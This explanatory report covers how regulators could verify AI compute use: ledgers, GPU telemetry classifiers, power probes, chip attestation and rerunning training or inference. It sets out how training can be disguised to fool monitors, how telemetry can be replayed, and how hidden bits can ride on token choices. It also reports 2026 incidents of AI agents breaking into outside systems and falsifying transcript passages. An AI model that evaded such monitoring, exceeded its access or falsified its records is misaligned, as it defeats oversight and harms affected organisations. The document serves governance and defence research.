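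The share that matched rose abruptly around day 108. In a restricted part of the trace, all but about 109 GPU-hours out of 252 million matched. That total would take at least 57,000 GPUs running for the entire 185 days, so nearly complete records are possible even in a very large fleet. The poor result for the whole period may reflect a change in what the operator logged or published rather than a limit on what it could know.

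Even a perfect match of this kind would not show what a job was for. The Shanghai researchers inferred each job's purpose from the division that ran it and from details such as its name. On the newer of their two clusters, they classified 94% of GPU time as pretraining and 0.8% as evaluation (testing models). The remaining 5% or so was debugging and "Other", the category for jobs they could not classify. By number of jobs, pretraining was only 3.2% and evaluation was 92.9%.

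These labels are believable because the laboratory's staff had little reason to mislead their colleagues, but nobody checked them against what the chips did. The categories also overlap. On the older cluster, jobs labelled pretraining took 69.5% of GPU time, but the true share was higher because a separate category for models that handle both images and text included the pretraining of those models. A regulator who asked for "pretraining hours" on both clusters would get two figures with different meanings.

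Kokolis and colleagues mostly group Meta's jobs by size instead. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs used 66% of GPU time on the larger cluster and 52% on the smaller one. A job's size is harder to get wrong than its name, and it can rule out some uses, since a job on one GPU can't be a large training run. But it doesn't distinguish a large training run from a large batch of inference.

### Training that contains inference

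Some jobs would be hard to label even if the operator knew everything about them. The Shanghai study, for example, describes most jobs on the newer cluster as evaluation when it discusses their purpose, but describes 96% of the logged tasks as inference when it analyses failures. Both labels are reasonable, because the researchers were running inference to evaluate a model.

Google's category of "bulk inference" includes work for distilling large models into smaller ones. Wongpanich and colleagues mention that some machines in this category had to wait for others during weight updates. At least part of what Google counted as inference was therefore a step in training.

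Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference more thoroughly. In an August 2026 technical report on a security incident, OpenAI mentions a training run in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) had to fill in a spreadsheet. An evaluation could use the same task, tools and kind of machine, but the company would not then use the result to update the model's weights.

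Suppose a reinforcement learning job runs on 1,000 chips for 30 days. The current model attempts tasks on 700 of them, while the other 300 calculate new weights and send them to the first group. If the operator labels the job by its purpose, all 720,000 chip-hours count as training. If it labels each chip by what it was running, 504,000 chip-hours count as inference and 216,000 as training. Two honest operators could report identical jobs differently, and a verifier comparing their reports would think that one did more than three times as much training as the other.

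When a model is updated while in service, the same chip-hours can serve both inference and training, which makes them hard to classify. Suppose a company updates its chat model every night, using 5% of that day's conversations. The chips that answered those users also produced training data, so the company could count 5% of the day's inference as training, or none of it. It may also choose the conversations only after labeling the day's chip-hours, and those labels would then be out of date.

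One solution would be to give each job record two fields, one for whether the job updates any weights and another for what the operator plans to do with the results. Training jobs would also need to list the earlier jobs whose outputs they used. An auditor could then trace the data back and apply whichever counting rule the law required. The operator would have to keep these links for as long as it might reuse the outputs.

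### What operators learned late

A correctly labelled job can still do things its operator does not know about. In at least two cases in 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and the company connected the intrusions to its agents only afterwards. In June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

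| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | July 11–13 | June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the US) |
| OpenAI connects it to its agents | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI informs the organisation | July 20 | September 10 |
| Delay before OpenAI knew | 7–9 days | Up to 54 days |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had relevant records well before it understood them. Its monitoring tools raised alerts about earlier activity on June 27 and July 5. After the first alert, staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the second, they took a compromised server offline, but cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

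A third alert, on July 19, at first seemed unrelated to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed three days earlier. Neither company's logs were enough to establish the link alone, but OpenAI made the connection the next day by comparing records with Hugging Face. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

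The Medicare case came to light through a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs. OpenAI must therefore have kept usable records for some weeks. If it had kept them for only the one to two weeks that NVIDIA describes for fast monitoring databases, the records of the June run would have been gone by August. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the break-in.

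### A log of actions is not an account of compute

The best outside look at OpenAI's records is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

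OpenAI, the operator, supplied all of this evidence, set the period under investigation, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR considers OpenAI forthcoming, and the company provided a fuller set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out gaps. The data still lacked a small part of the activity, and the investigators had to reconstruct some of the times. About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that the agents had falsified.

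These transcripts record what an agent did and in what order, but not which chips ran it or for how long. An account of compute covers the chips and the time, and either record can be complete while the other is missing. OpenAI had started the July evaluations on its own machines, so a compute account could have listed every chip-hour correctly, under the correct label, without any sign of the break-in.

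The amount of computing may also have been too small to stand out. METR describes the transcripts as extremely long but notes that OpenAI withheld some of the numbers, so outsiders can only guess at the total. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had a million tokens and the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, the total would be 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, counting two operations per parameter and ignoring attention. H100s running at 5% of their peak rate would need about 1,460 chip-hours, or two chips for a month. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, but even 50,000 transcripts of that length would occupy about 80 chips for a month. That is less than 0.1% of the available time in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

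A compute account might have been more useful during the clean-up. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of research models mainly responsible for the attack. On July 29, the company found one more version still running with little traffic and shut it down. A model that is ready to answer requests takes up memory on its accelerators even when few requests arrive. If the staff had checked which model was loaded on each occupied chip, they might have found the last version sooner.

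## Experiments in telling training from inference

The laboratories in those studies could label their own jobs from names and staff lists, but a verifier who doubts a label has to rely on measurements. Two experiments published in 2026 tested such measurements, one using the GPU's built-in counters and the other using a probe on its power cable. Both methods correctly distinguished training from inference in more than 95% of cases, but the researchers used only a few chips and chose the programs themselves.

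### What training adds

Inference needs only forward passes. Training also needs backward passes and, at the end of each step, an optimizer update that changes the weights. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as many operations as inference and roughly three times the energy.

This ratio is of limited use to a monitor, because the monitor does not know how many tokens the chip processed. A chip that trains on 1,000 tokens a second does about as much arithmetic as one that runs inference on 3,000. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference used less power than training, but a difference between averages is not enough to tell what a particular chip is doing.

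The order of events is more distinctive. Forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The optimizer update that follows does little arithmetic but must read and rewrite every weight it changes, so memory speed limits it and the chip's power draw drops briefly at every training step.

Training also needs more memory than inference. With a common optimizer, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, which hold the weight, its gradient (the adjustment that the backward pass calculates) and some running averages. Inference in 16-bit numbers needs 2 bytes per parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training therefore needs about 112 gigabytes and inference 14, not counting activations or the working data for users' conversations.

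The third difference is traffic between chips. Groups of chips that train copies of one model normally exchange gradients after every step. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of gradients in 16-bit numbers, while 10,000 tokens of text produced by inference take up about 40 kilobytes. Operators also split large models across chips for inference, so heavy traffic within a group is weak evidence of training. Scher and Thiergart therefore look at the traffic between groups, which is light during inference.

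Inference can also look like training. A language model first reads the user's whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding, which is limited by memory speed. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and calculated how many operations each performed per byte moved to or from memory. In 101 of them (35%), this ratio fell within the range for training, and for prefill with 32-bit numbers it was almost identical to the ratio for training. A verifier therefore has to look at how the measurements change over time.

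### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used NVML to take nine readings from each chip every second: how busy the chip and its memory each were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the amounts of data sent and received over the chip's connection to the rest of the server.

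The researchers cut the readings into overlapping windows of 30 seconds and summarised each window in 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then labelled each window as training or not.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows as training (false-positive rate). Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows, so a monitor would not have to wait long for a result.

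Rahman and Tajdari put all the windows from each run either in the data used to build the classifier or in the data used to test it. But the classifier could still have been built with examples from another run of the same program. When they held back every run of one ordinary program at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6%, which is only slightly lower. This figure is more relevant to a verifier, who will encounter programs that were not in the collection.

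The paper presents the 98.2% figure as a result for undisguised work, but it is based on 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all of the 421 training runs that the researchers had disguised. The classifier also had examples of the same disguises to learn from. It is therefore hard to tell from this figure how well the classifier would handle either honest operators or cheats who invent new disguises. The separate results for each are more informative.

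The classifier also worked on chips it had no data from. The researchers tested it on each of nine GPU models in turn, using a version built with data from the other eight. It was 100% accurate for eight of the nine and at least 99.4% accurate for the B200. Classifiers built with data from a single GPU model were less accurate on other models. When both models were data-centre chips, accuracy stayed above 90%, but a classifier built on one consumer card often classified fewer than half of the windows correctly on a data-centre chip.

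The near-perfect scores are probably partly due to the design of the test. When a chip was left out of the classifier's training data, many of its programs were still included because they also ran on the other eight chips. On the laptop GPU, the classifier scored 100% when trained on data from other chips, but only 95% when trained on data from the laptop itself and tested on programs it had not seen. New programs may therefore be harder for the classifier than new chips, at least among NVIDIA's products.

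### How many alarms would be right

A false-positive rate of 3% sounds low, but its effect depends on how much training there is to find. Let p be the share of monitored windows that are really training:

share of alarms that are right = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 windows and 1% of them are training. The classifier flags 99 of the 100 training windows. It also flags about 303 of the 9,900 others, so only about a quarter of the windows it flags are training.

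| Share of windows that are training | Correct alarms per 10,000 windows | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

In the experiment, 97.4% of alarms were right, because slightly more than half of the windows were training. A real cluster is unlikely to have that mix. On the newer cluster at Shanghai AI Laboratory, pretraining took up 94% of GPU time, so nearly every alarm would have been right, but the operator disclosed the training anyway. Alarms are most useful in a cluster that the operator has declared inference-only, where every alarm is false if the operator is honest.

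The classifier gives a probability for each window, so a verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before raising one. This stricter threshold also misses more training, which lowers recall. Even if recall stayed the same and 1% of windows were training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half the alarms to be right, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten.

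Combining windows could help much more. An hour contains 120 separate 30-second windows. If false alarms occur at random, a chip running inference would set off about four of them in an hour, while a chip running training would set off an alarm in nearly all 120 windows, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But if the 3% comes mainly from a few services whose power and memory use resemble training, those services would set off alarms all day, and combining windows would not help. The overlap between prefill and training makes this likely for at least some services.

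The same error would distort compute accounting. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, a month of pure inference would appear to include 2.2 million chip-hours of training, about what 3,060 chips supply in a month. A verifier who knew the false-positive rate could subtract those hours. But the rate depends on the mix of services, and each percentage point of error in the rate changes the training estimate by the equivalent of 1,000 chips, which is a lot if the aim is to rule out hidden projects that use a few thousand.

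### Measuring power from outside

The nine counters are useful only if the software reports them accurately, so a verifier would prefer a second source. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug during 49 workloads on a desktop computer. In ordinary workloads, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt NVML reported, and the whole computer used 68–80 watts more than NVML reported for the GPU. In some disguised runs, the gap was 180–230 watts, so even a cheap external meter detected activity that the GPU's counters missed.

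In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used only an external measurement. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in current from the magnetic field around a wire, onto the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. NVML, read once a second, would have given 45 numbers in the same five seconds.

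The experiment used recordings of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, with ten recordings of each. Another 250 recordings covered 25 types of non-AI work, including an idle chip, for a total of 930. A two-stage random forest classified each recording as AI or non-AI work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for always answering "training".

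The classifier used only the shape of the signal, not its strength, so an operator could not fool it just by running the chip at lower power. Almost all the useful information was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200. The classifier was still 94.6% accurate with 1/256 as many readings. Monitoring equipment could therefore be much simpler than the laboratory's, though it would still need to take readings far more often than NVML does at once a second.

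The result may not apply to inference that includes decoding, because the experiment recorded only forward passes over text. This made the comparison strict, since the same model processed batches of the same size in training and inference. But a chat service spends much of its time decoding, which depends on memory speed, as the optimizer update does. A service that keeps switching between prefill and decoding might therefore produce dips in power that resemble those from optimizer updates.

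Second, every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, because these models finished a step within a few seconds. Korthikanti and colleagues' trillion-parameter model took 71 seconds per step. If the update comes once per step, a five-second recording would have at most a 7% chance of capturing all of it. Longer recordings would solve this but produce more data.

### Timing probes and detailed profiling

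A verifier could also give the chip a task and time the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with other work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested four tasks that don't require trusting the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) or its counters. Three are calculations: a search for a number that meets a random condition, a chain of steps that have to run one after another, and a multiplication of large tables. On NVIDIA's T4, an older and smaller GPU, a model that used 9 gigabytes of memory delayed the search more than one that used 2 gigabytes.

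The fourth task tests memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a result that depends on it. In the experiment, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of on the chip. This delay revealed that a model with 72 billion parameters had pushed some of the data off the chip.

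None of these tasks separates training from inference. Monfared and colleagues ran the tasks alongside inference only, and found that they reveal how busy a chip is or how full its memory is. The researchers did not calculate false-positive or false-negative rates. The three calculations also compete with the chip's real work and noticeably slow it. The memory test hardly slows the chip, but it takes up most of the memory that legitimate work would need.

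That drawback matters less when a chip is supposed to be idle. An operator who writes "idle" or "maintenance" in a job record could keep the verifier's random data on the chips as evidence that the entry is true. If the data fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, only 20 are left. Hidden training would still be possible, since a model can be spread over many chips, but it would be slower and more awkward. An operator might also let a spare GPU of the same type answer in place of the busy one, which the tests were not designed to prevent.

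Detailed profiling provides much more information but has drawbacks. Xu and colleagues' tool Wave uses NVIDIA's Nsight Compute to count each kernel's operations and memory traffic. Its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes checks on whether a model running inference is larger or smaller than the operator claims, with tests on two consumer cards and the H100. These tests set the claimed limit 25% above or below the true size. Rahman and Tajdari credit Wave with 87–93% accuracy at identifying inference workloads.

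Those figures are not comparable with the 98.2%, because Wave measures something different. That information could matter for rules that apply only to large models, and a classifier that separates training from inference cannot provide it. But the overhead of Nsight Compute, described earlier, is too high for continuous use. A verifier could perhaps profile a service for a few seconds now and then, and use the low-overhead counters to check that nothing had changed in between.

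### Results on disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari wrote training programs meant to look like other work, tested the classifier on them, and then retrained it with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would perform on an unfamiliar family, they held back each one in turn and trained the classifier on the rest.

Average detection was 92.2% across the 20 families, and 95.2% without the two that the researchers designed after studying the classifier's inner workings. Detection for those two was 43% and 87%. Three other families were below 90%, the lowest at 59%. Disguised training that used several GPUs was much easier to find, with at least 99.6% detected.

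The averages give each family equal weight, but an operator who could test several disguises would use the one that worked best, so a verifier should plan for a figure closer to 43% than to 92%. However, a verifier can check many windows of the same job. A job that sets off alarms in 43% of its windows would still stand out from a service that does so in 3%, provided that the false alarms are not concentrated in a few honest services.

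Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on all 17 of their models, adding 680 recordings. The ranges below are 95% intervals across the models.

| Disguised training | Detected with no disguised examples | Detected with examples of the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four disguises | 74–100% | at least 99% |
| The hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The hardest disguise, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

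The added rule looks for the brief drop in power during an optimizer update. Its performance is the most encouraging result in either paper, because training requires these updates. But the researchers already knew which disguise the classifier had missed when they wrote the rule, even if that disguise was new to the classifier. The rule also produced some false alarms on recordings that they had not used to set its threshold.

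Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest disguise resembles the one detected 43% of the time using NVML. They suggest that the faster probe makes such disguises much harder to carry out, which is plausible, but the two studies used different models, chips and programs. They also misquote the earlier study's average for unfamiliar disguises as 98.2% instead of 92.2%.

### Is disguise cheap?

Scher and Thiergart, writing before these experiments, expected operators to fool many such methods easily. They suggested that a state could tolerate a slowdown of, for example, 20% to make its training look like inference. Rahman and Tajdari conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that defenders have a structural advantage, because no disguise can remove the energy that weight updates need, and that disguise is not worthwhile at the scale of frontier training.

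The measured slowdowns are larger than Scher and Thiergart guessed. For the four models whose slowdowns Gargiulo and Kulp list, disguised training ran 28% to 69% slower than ordinary training, so the same run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. This would be expensive for a tenant who pays by the hour, and most of the disguises failed anyway. The 2026 results are good news for cloud companies that want to check their customers.

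A state might accept this slowdown, since 20,000 hidden chips would still do as much training as 6,100 to 14,400 chips used openly. That is within the range that Baker and colleagues want compute accounting to rule out. The energy argument does not rule this out either, because a given amount of power limits how much training a state can do but does not stop it from disguising that training.

Detection also depends on whether the classifier has been retrained on the evader's latest disguises. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier missed up to 94% of the runs in the last round before retraining. After retraining, it detected every run that used a disguise it had examples of. In the experiment, the evader always handed over its programs afterwards. A real evader who succeeded would not, and the verifier would have no reason to retrain. The researchers treat an evader with inside knowledge of the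 classifier as a disaster scenario, but a rival state's intelligence services might well obtain a copy.

Both experiments also tested the ingenuity of only two people, and neither included the kind of opponent Scher and Thiergart had in mind, one with a large budget and months to prepare. The results do support their proposal for brief code inspections, since recent, correctly labelled examples improved detection more than anything else did. The evidence so far favours the monitor over an ordinary tenant, but it doesn't settle whether one state could evade another's monitoring. Even the conclusion about ordinary tenants assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings, and ensuring that requires secure hardware or independent sensors.

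### What the experiments leave out

The most obvious difference between these experiments and frontier training is size. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. The 1,404 runs lasted less than three minutes on average, while frontier training takes months on thousands of chips. Detection may be easier at that scale because all the chips in a training job pause and resume together, a pattern a verifier could look for. The high detection rates with several GPUs also suggest this.

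The reason for those high rates is uncertain, however. The paper partly attributes them to traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, but none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic. The classifier can only have used indirect effects, such as changes in power while chips wait for each other. Larger clusters use other kinds of network between servers, where these effects might differ.

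Neither collection represents a busy online service. Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many users at once among their main omissions, along with common kinds of data processing. This matters because false alarms come from honest work, and most honest inference runs on large services. The false-alarm rate for those services could be higher or lower than 3.06%.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem. In the earlier example of a job on 1,000 chips, a perfect classifier would label the 700 chips that generated answers as running inference. That label would be correct for those chips, but the whole job was training. Power readings cannot show how an answer will be used after a chip produces it. Nor can they show how synthetic data will be used, and a developer may train another model on it weeks later.

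Some reinforcement learning systems generate answers for several minutes and then update the weights on the same chips. A verifier who labelled each time window separately would get a mixture of training and inference, and one who gave the whole job its most common label would call it inference. Neither experiment lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. This may be the most serious omission for a verifier who wants to know how much computing went into a model. Better sensors would not fix it, and the links between job records suggested earlier would help more.

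All the chips tested came from NVIDIA. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and the chips of AMD and Huawei have their own counters, and their power use may follow different patterns. The physical differences between training and inference apply to all of them, so the method should in principle work on them too, but it would need new examples from each. Classifiers transferred poorly from consumer cards to data-centre chips, so a classifier built for one kind of hardware may not work on another.

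### A public archive of labelled readings

Many of these gaps are due to a shortage of data. Leading AI companies have many chips but little reason to publish minute-by-minute records of what those chips were doing. Independent researchers can label their runs accurately but have few chips. Publicly funded projects that develop open models have many chips and can label their runs accurately. One proposal is for these projects to publish their GPU readings in a shared archive, with a label for each job.

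Switzerland's Alps supercomputer would be a natural place to start. It has more than 10,000 of NVIDIA's GH200 chips, and Apertus, an open language model, was trained on it. Apertus's developers have already published its weights and training data, so publishing power and memory readings would reveal little that is still secret. Other public clusters could add readings from different chips and, later, measurements from external probes. Gargiulo and Kulp have released all their recordings, which could be an early contribution.

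Such an archive would not check anyone with something to hide, because participation would be voluntary. A company could join for appearances while refusing real inspection. Software readings could also be false, although a public research cluster has little motive to fake them. The greater risk is that evaders would use the archive to learn what ordinary inference looks like and to practise evading classifiers built on the same data. A verifier could reduce this risk by keeping its own classifier and some of its examples private.

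The archive would be most useful for measuring false alarms, which researchers can study without any examples of cheating. A few months of labelled inference from services with real users would show whether false alarms are random or concentrated in particular services. If the archive also included reinforcement learning, with the generating and updating stages labelled separately, researchers could test whether a job's overall pattern reveals training that can't be detected from a single window.

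## Checking reports when the operator controls the telemetry

The experimenters who distinguished training from inference took their own readings, so they had no reason to doubt the data. An operator who wants to deceive a verifier could falsify the classifier's input. For example, the operator could record the counters during a month of inference and send the recording again while the same chips train a model. The classifier would correctly label the recording as inference, but the verifier would learn nothing about what the chips were doing when it was sent. Ledgers have the same weakness, since anyone who controls a scheduler's database can edit its entries.

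### Three conditions for trustworthy readings

How serious this is depends on who is hiding the work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari assume that a tenant controls only its own programs. The cloud company controls the operating system and the hardware, so it can read the counters without the tenant's help. An operator hiding from a regulator controls all the software and can return any numbers it likes. Against such an operator, the results hold only under three conditions:

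- **A protected reading path.** The monitoring program has to read the counters from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as an isolated part of the GPU's firmware.
- **Signed transmission.** The hardware signs each batch of readings with a secret key. The signature also covers a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just sent, so the operator cannot send an old batch again.
- **Verified monitoring software.** A check at start-up confirms that the program and its classifier are the approved versions. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

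All three are necessary. A signature on a forged reading proves only that nobody changed the reading after it was signed. Rahman and Tajdari did not build this protection, and they present it as the next problem for hardware engineers.

### Attestation by the chip

Attestation could supply the signature and the software check. It extends the identity check described earlier, in which a chip signs a random number with its secret key. On a chip like the H100, it works roughly as follows:

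1. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot checks that the firmware has an approved signature before running it.
2. The chip calculates a hash (a short code, or digest) of the software it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the hash together with the verifier's nonce.
4. The verifier compares the hash with that of the approved software.

A correct reply shows that a chip with a genuine key was running approved software at that moment, but the operator might load something else an hour later. Baker and colleagues suggest removing the option to turn off secure boot, sending queries at random times, or adding a counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved firmware.

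Approved software could also sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. The operator could still withhold some certificates, for example by handing over only 497 of 500. Baker and colleagues propose that the chip keep a running count in storage the operator cannot edit, so the verifier would notice that three were missing. Together, the certificates and the count would provide a nearly complete record of jobs on known chips. In 2025, only a limited, open-source version of these certificates existed. A full version would also have to recognise model weights and data that an operator had disguised, which is still an unsolved problem.

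Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, in several cases alone and on small budgets. Engineers can correct some flaws with new firmware, but flaws in the circuits usually last as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. When rival states are checking each other, a chip maker could also work with the operator to build in a hidden weakness.

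Citing an earlier paper, Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that protected computing on GPUs did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. Until protected computing covers such work, attestation suits small, well-defined tasks better than frontier training. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has used the technology in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic.

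Ansari also compares three ways to count a chip's operations securely. Adapting the existing performance counters is the cheapest but also the weakest, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. The second option spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with its own licence check. Each circuit would need 40,000 transistors, so together they would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The third puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in or out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system.

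### Network taps and sealed power sensors

With separate devices, the verifier does not have to trust the chip. A network tap copies some of the data passing through a cable. The verifier then uses trusted machines to check whether this traffic fits the declared work, for instance by rerunning a sample of the small programs that the servers sent to their GPUs.

A tap would be most informative between individual chips, but those links carry terabytes a second and are often built into the same package as the chip, so engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the server to add one. Links between servers are easier to reach and carry around 100 gigabytes a second, which would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. The tap therefore has to keep a random sample or process the data immediately. It is also useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator provides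 the key. Baker and colleagues describe the analysis as unsolved, because nobody has shown how to conclude from such logs that a cluster ran only the declared work.

A power sensor is simpler. Sealing it against tampering protects its readings but does not reduce the errors in estimating operations from electricity use.

The operator may fear that such a device contains a hidden transmitter, and the verifier may fear that the operator will replace it. Baker and colleagues propose that everyone use one simple, public design with no internet connection. The operator would scan the devices and take apart a random sample, while the verifier would put the installed ones in tamper-evident enclosures and inspect some of them.

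Keeping errors small might require a sensor on every chip. One estimate put NVIDIA's H100 shipments in 2024 alone at 1.5 to 2 million, so covering every chip would take millions of sensors. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would make it easier to hide work. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed the sensors and sealed enclosures among the things still to be designed or found. Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe has since worked on one GPU that they controlled, but not in a sealed box in an opponent's data centre.

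### Limits on communication between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the links between groups of chips, an approach that does not depend on the operator's telemetry. Ansari describes a proposal to keep communication outside an approved group of chips, or pod, below 1 gigabyte a second. Either an inspector would check the cables and switches, or the chips would enforce the limit themselves.

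The effect of the limit depends on whether it applies to the whole pod or to each chip. If a pod of 128 chips shares 1 gigabyte a second, sending the 140 gigabytes of gradients from a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 seconds. If each chip may send 1 gigabyte a second, it takes about 1.1 seconds. Methods that cut the traffic 500-fold, like those in the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, would reduce the 140 seconds to 0.28 seconds.

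Ansari found no published calculation of a limit that would stop frontier training without restricting other large-scale computing. Ansari considers cluster-size limits achievable in the near term but limits built into chips speculative. Start-ups were already training models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, so a limit that works today may need tightening before engineers finish installing it.

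### Rerunning training

None of these devices establishes that a declared training run produced the declared model. For that, the verifier can repeat parts of it. Ansari traces the idea to Jia and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that developers save checkpoints so that somebody else could replay the steps between them. Shavit adapted this for regulation in 2023. Firmware on the chips would save and hash the weights at intervals, and inspectors would examine the logs from a sample of chips. A typical check would have four steps:

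1. During training, the operator saves checkpoints and sends the verifier a hash of each.
2. Afterwards, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. The operator loads the earlier checkpoint, the training data and the code onto a cluster that both sides guard.
4. The cluster confirms that the files match their hashes, repeats the training between the two checkpoints, and compares the result with the later one.

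A match shows that the declared calculation gives the declared result, but not that the operator obtained the result that way. Choi and colleagues examined this gap in 2023. According to Baker and colleagues, the attacks Choi's team considered include joining records from different runs and choosing the starting weights or data order to fit a false account. Their main defence is to take the starting weights and data order from random numbers that the operator cannot choose. They also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data, as a genuine one should.

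Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but note that the experimental tests were limited. Reinforcement learning is particularly difficult because the model generates its own data during the run, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance.

The code may also be deceptive. A program presented as training a model could instead copy finished weights that the operator has hidden in the training data. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to follow the standard structure of training, with separate parts for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. The update code could be limited to, say, 10,000 characters, which leaves little room for deception. The verifier would then concentrate on the forward pass, where an operator has more freedom.

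### Rerunning inference

For inference, the verifier reruns a random sample of prompts and compares the answers. Even an honest operator may fail an exact comparison, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the sum to 1,000, adds the other 4, and again gets 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 to get 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a language model, a difference this small can occasionally change the next token, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

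Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the operator can make exact replay possible by recording a few facts. The order of additions depends on the chip model, the exact weights, the way the model is split across chips, the software versions, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while a service is running, and recording it takes one whole number per forward pass. In a 2026 experiment, Cankaya reproduced the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model by simulating the original order of additions in software. The simulator is not yet efficient, and frontier models are far larger.

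Cankaya summarises three 2025 projects by other researchers that approach the same problem in different ways. Verde fixed the order of operations and used 32-bit numbers to get identical results on several types of NVIDIA GPU, but 32-bit arithmetic is slower than the formats most services use. DiFR accepts small differences and tests statistically whether the declared model could have produced the answer. It can detect, for example, when an operator uses a more coarsely rounded version of the model. The third project studied how much stolen data an attacker could hide in the variation that remains even when replay is honest, and greatly reduced the upper limit on that amount.

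Exact replay matters mainly because it requires every token to match, which prevents an operator from hiding information in the choice of tokens. If a verifier has to tolerate some variation, the operator can send a hidden bit by choosing between two acceptable tokens.

### How many samples are enough

A verifier can learn a lot from rerunning a tiny part of the work. Suppose a fraction f of the declared segments is false. A random check then lands on a true segment with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all do so with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore:

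probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. Cankaya calculates the results for other sample sizes:

| Random checks | If 1% of segments are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
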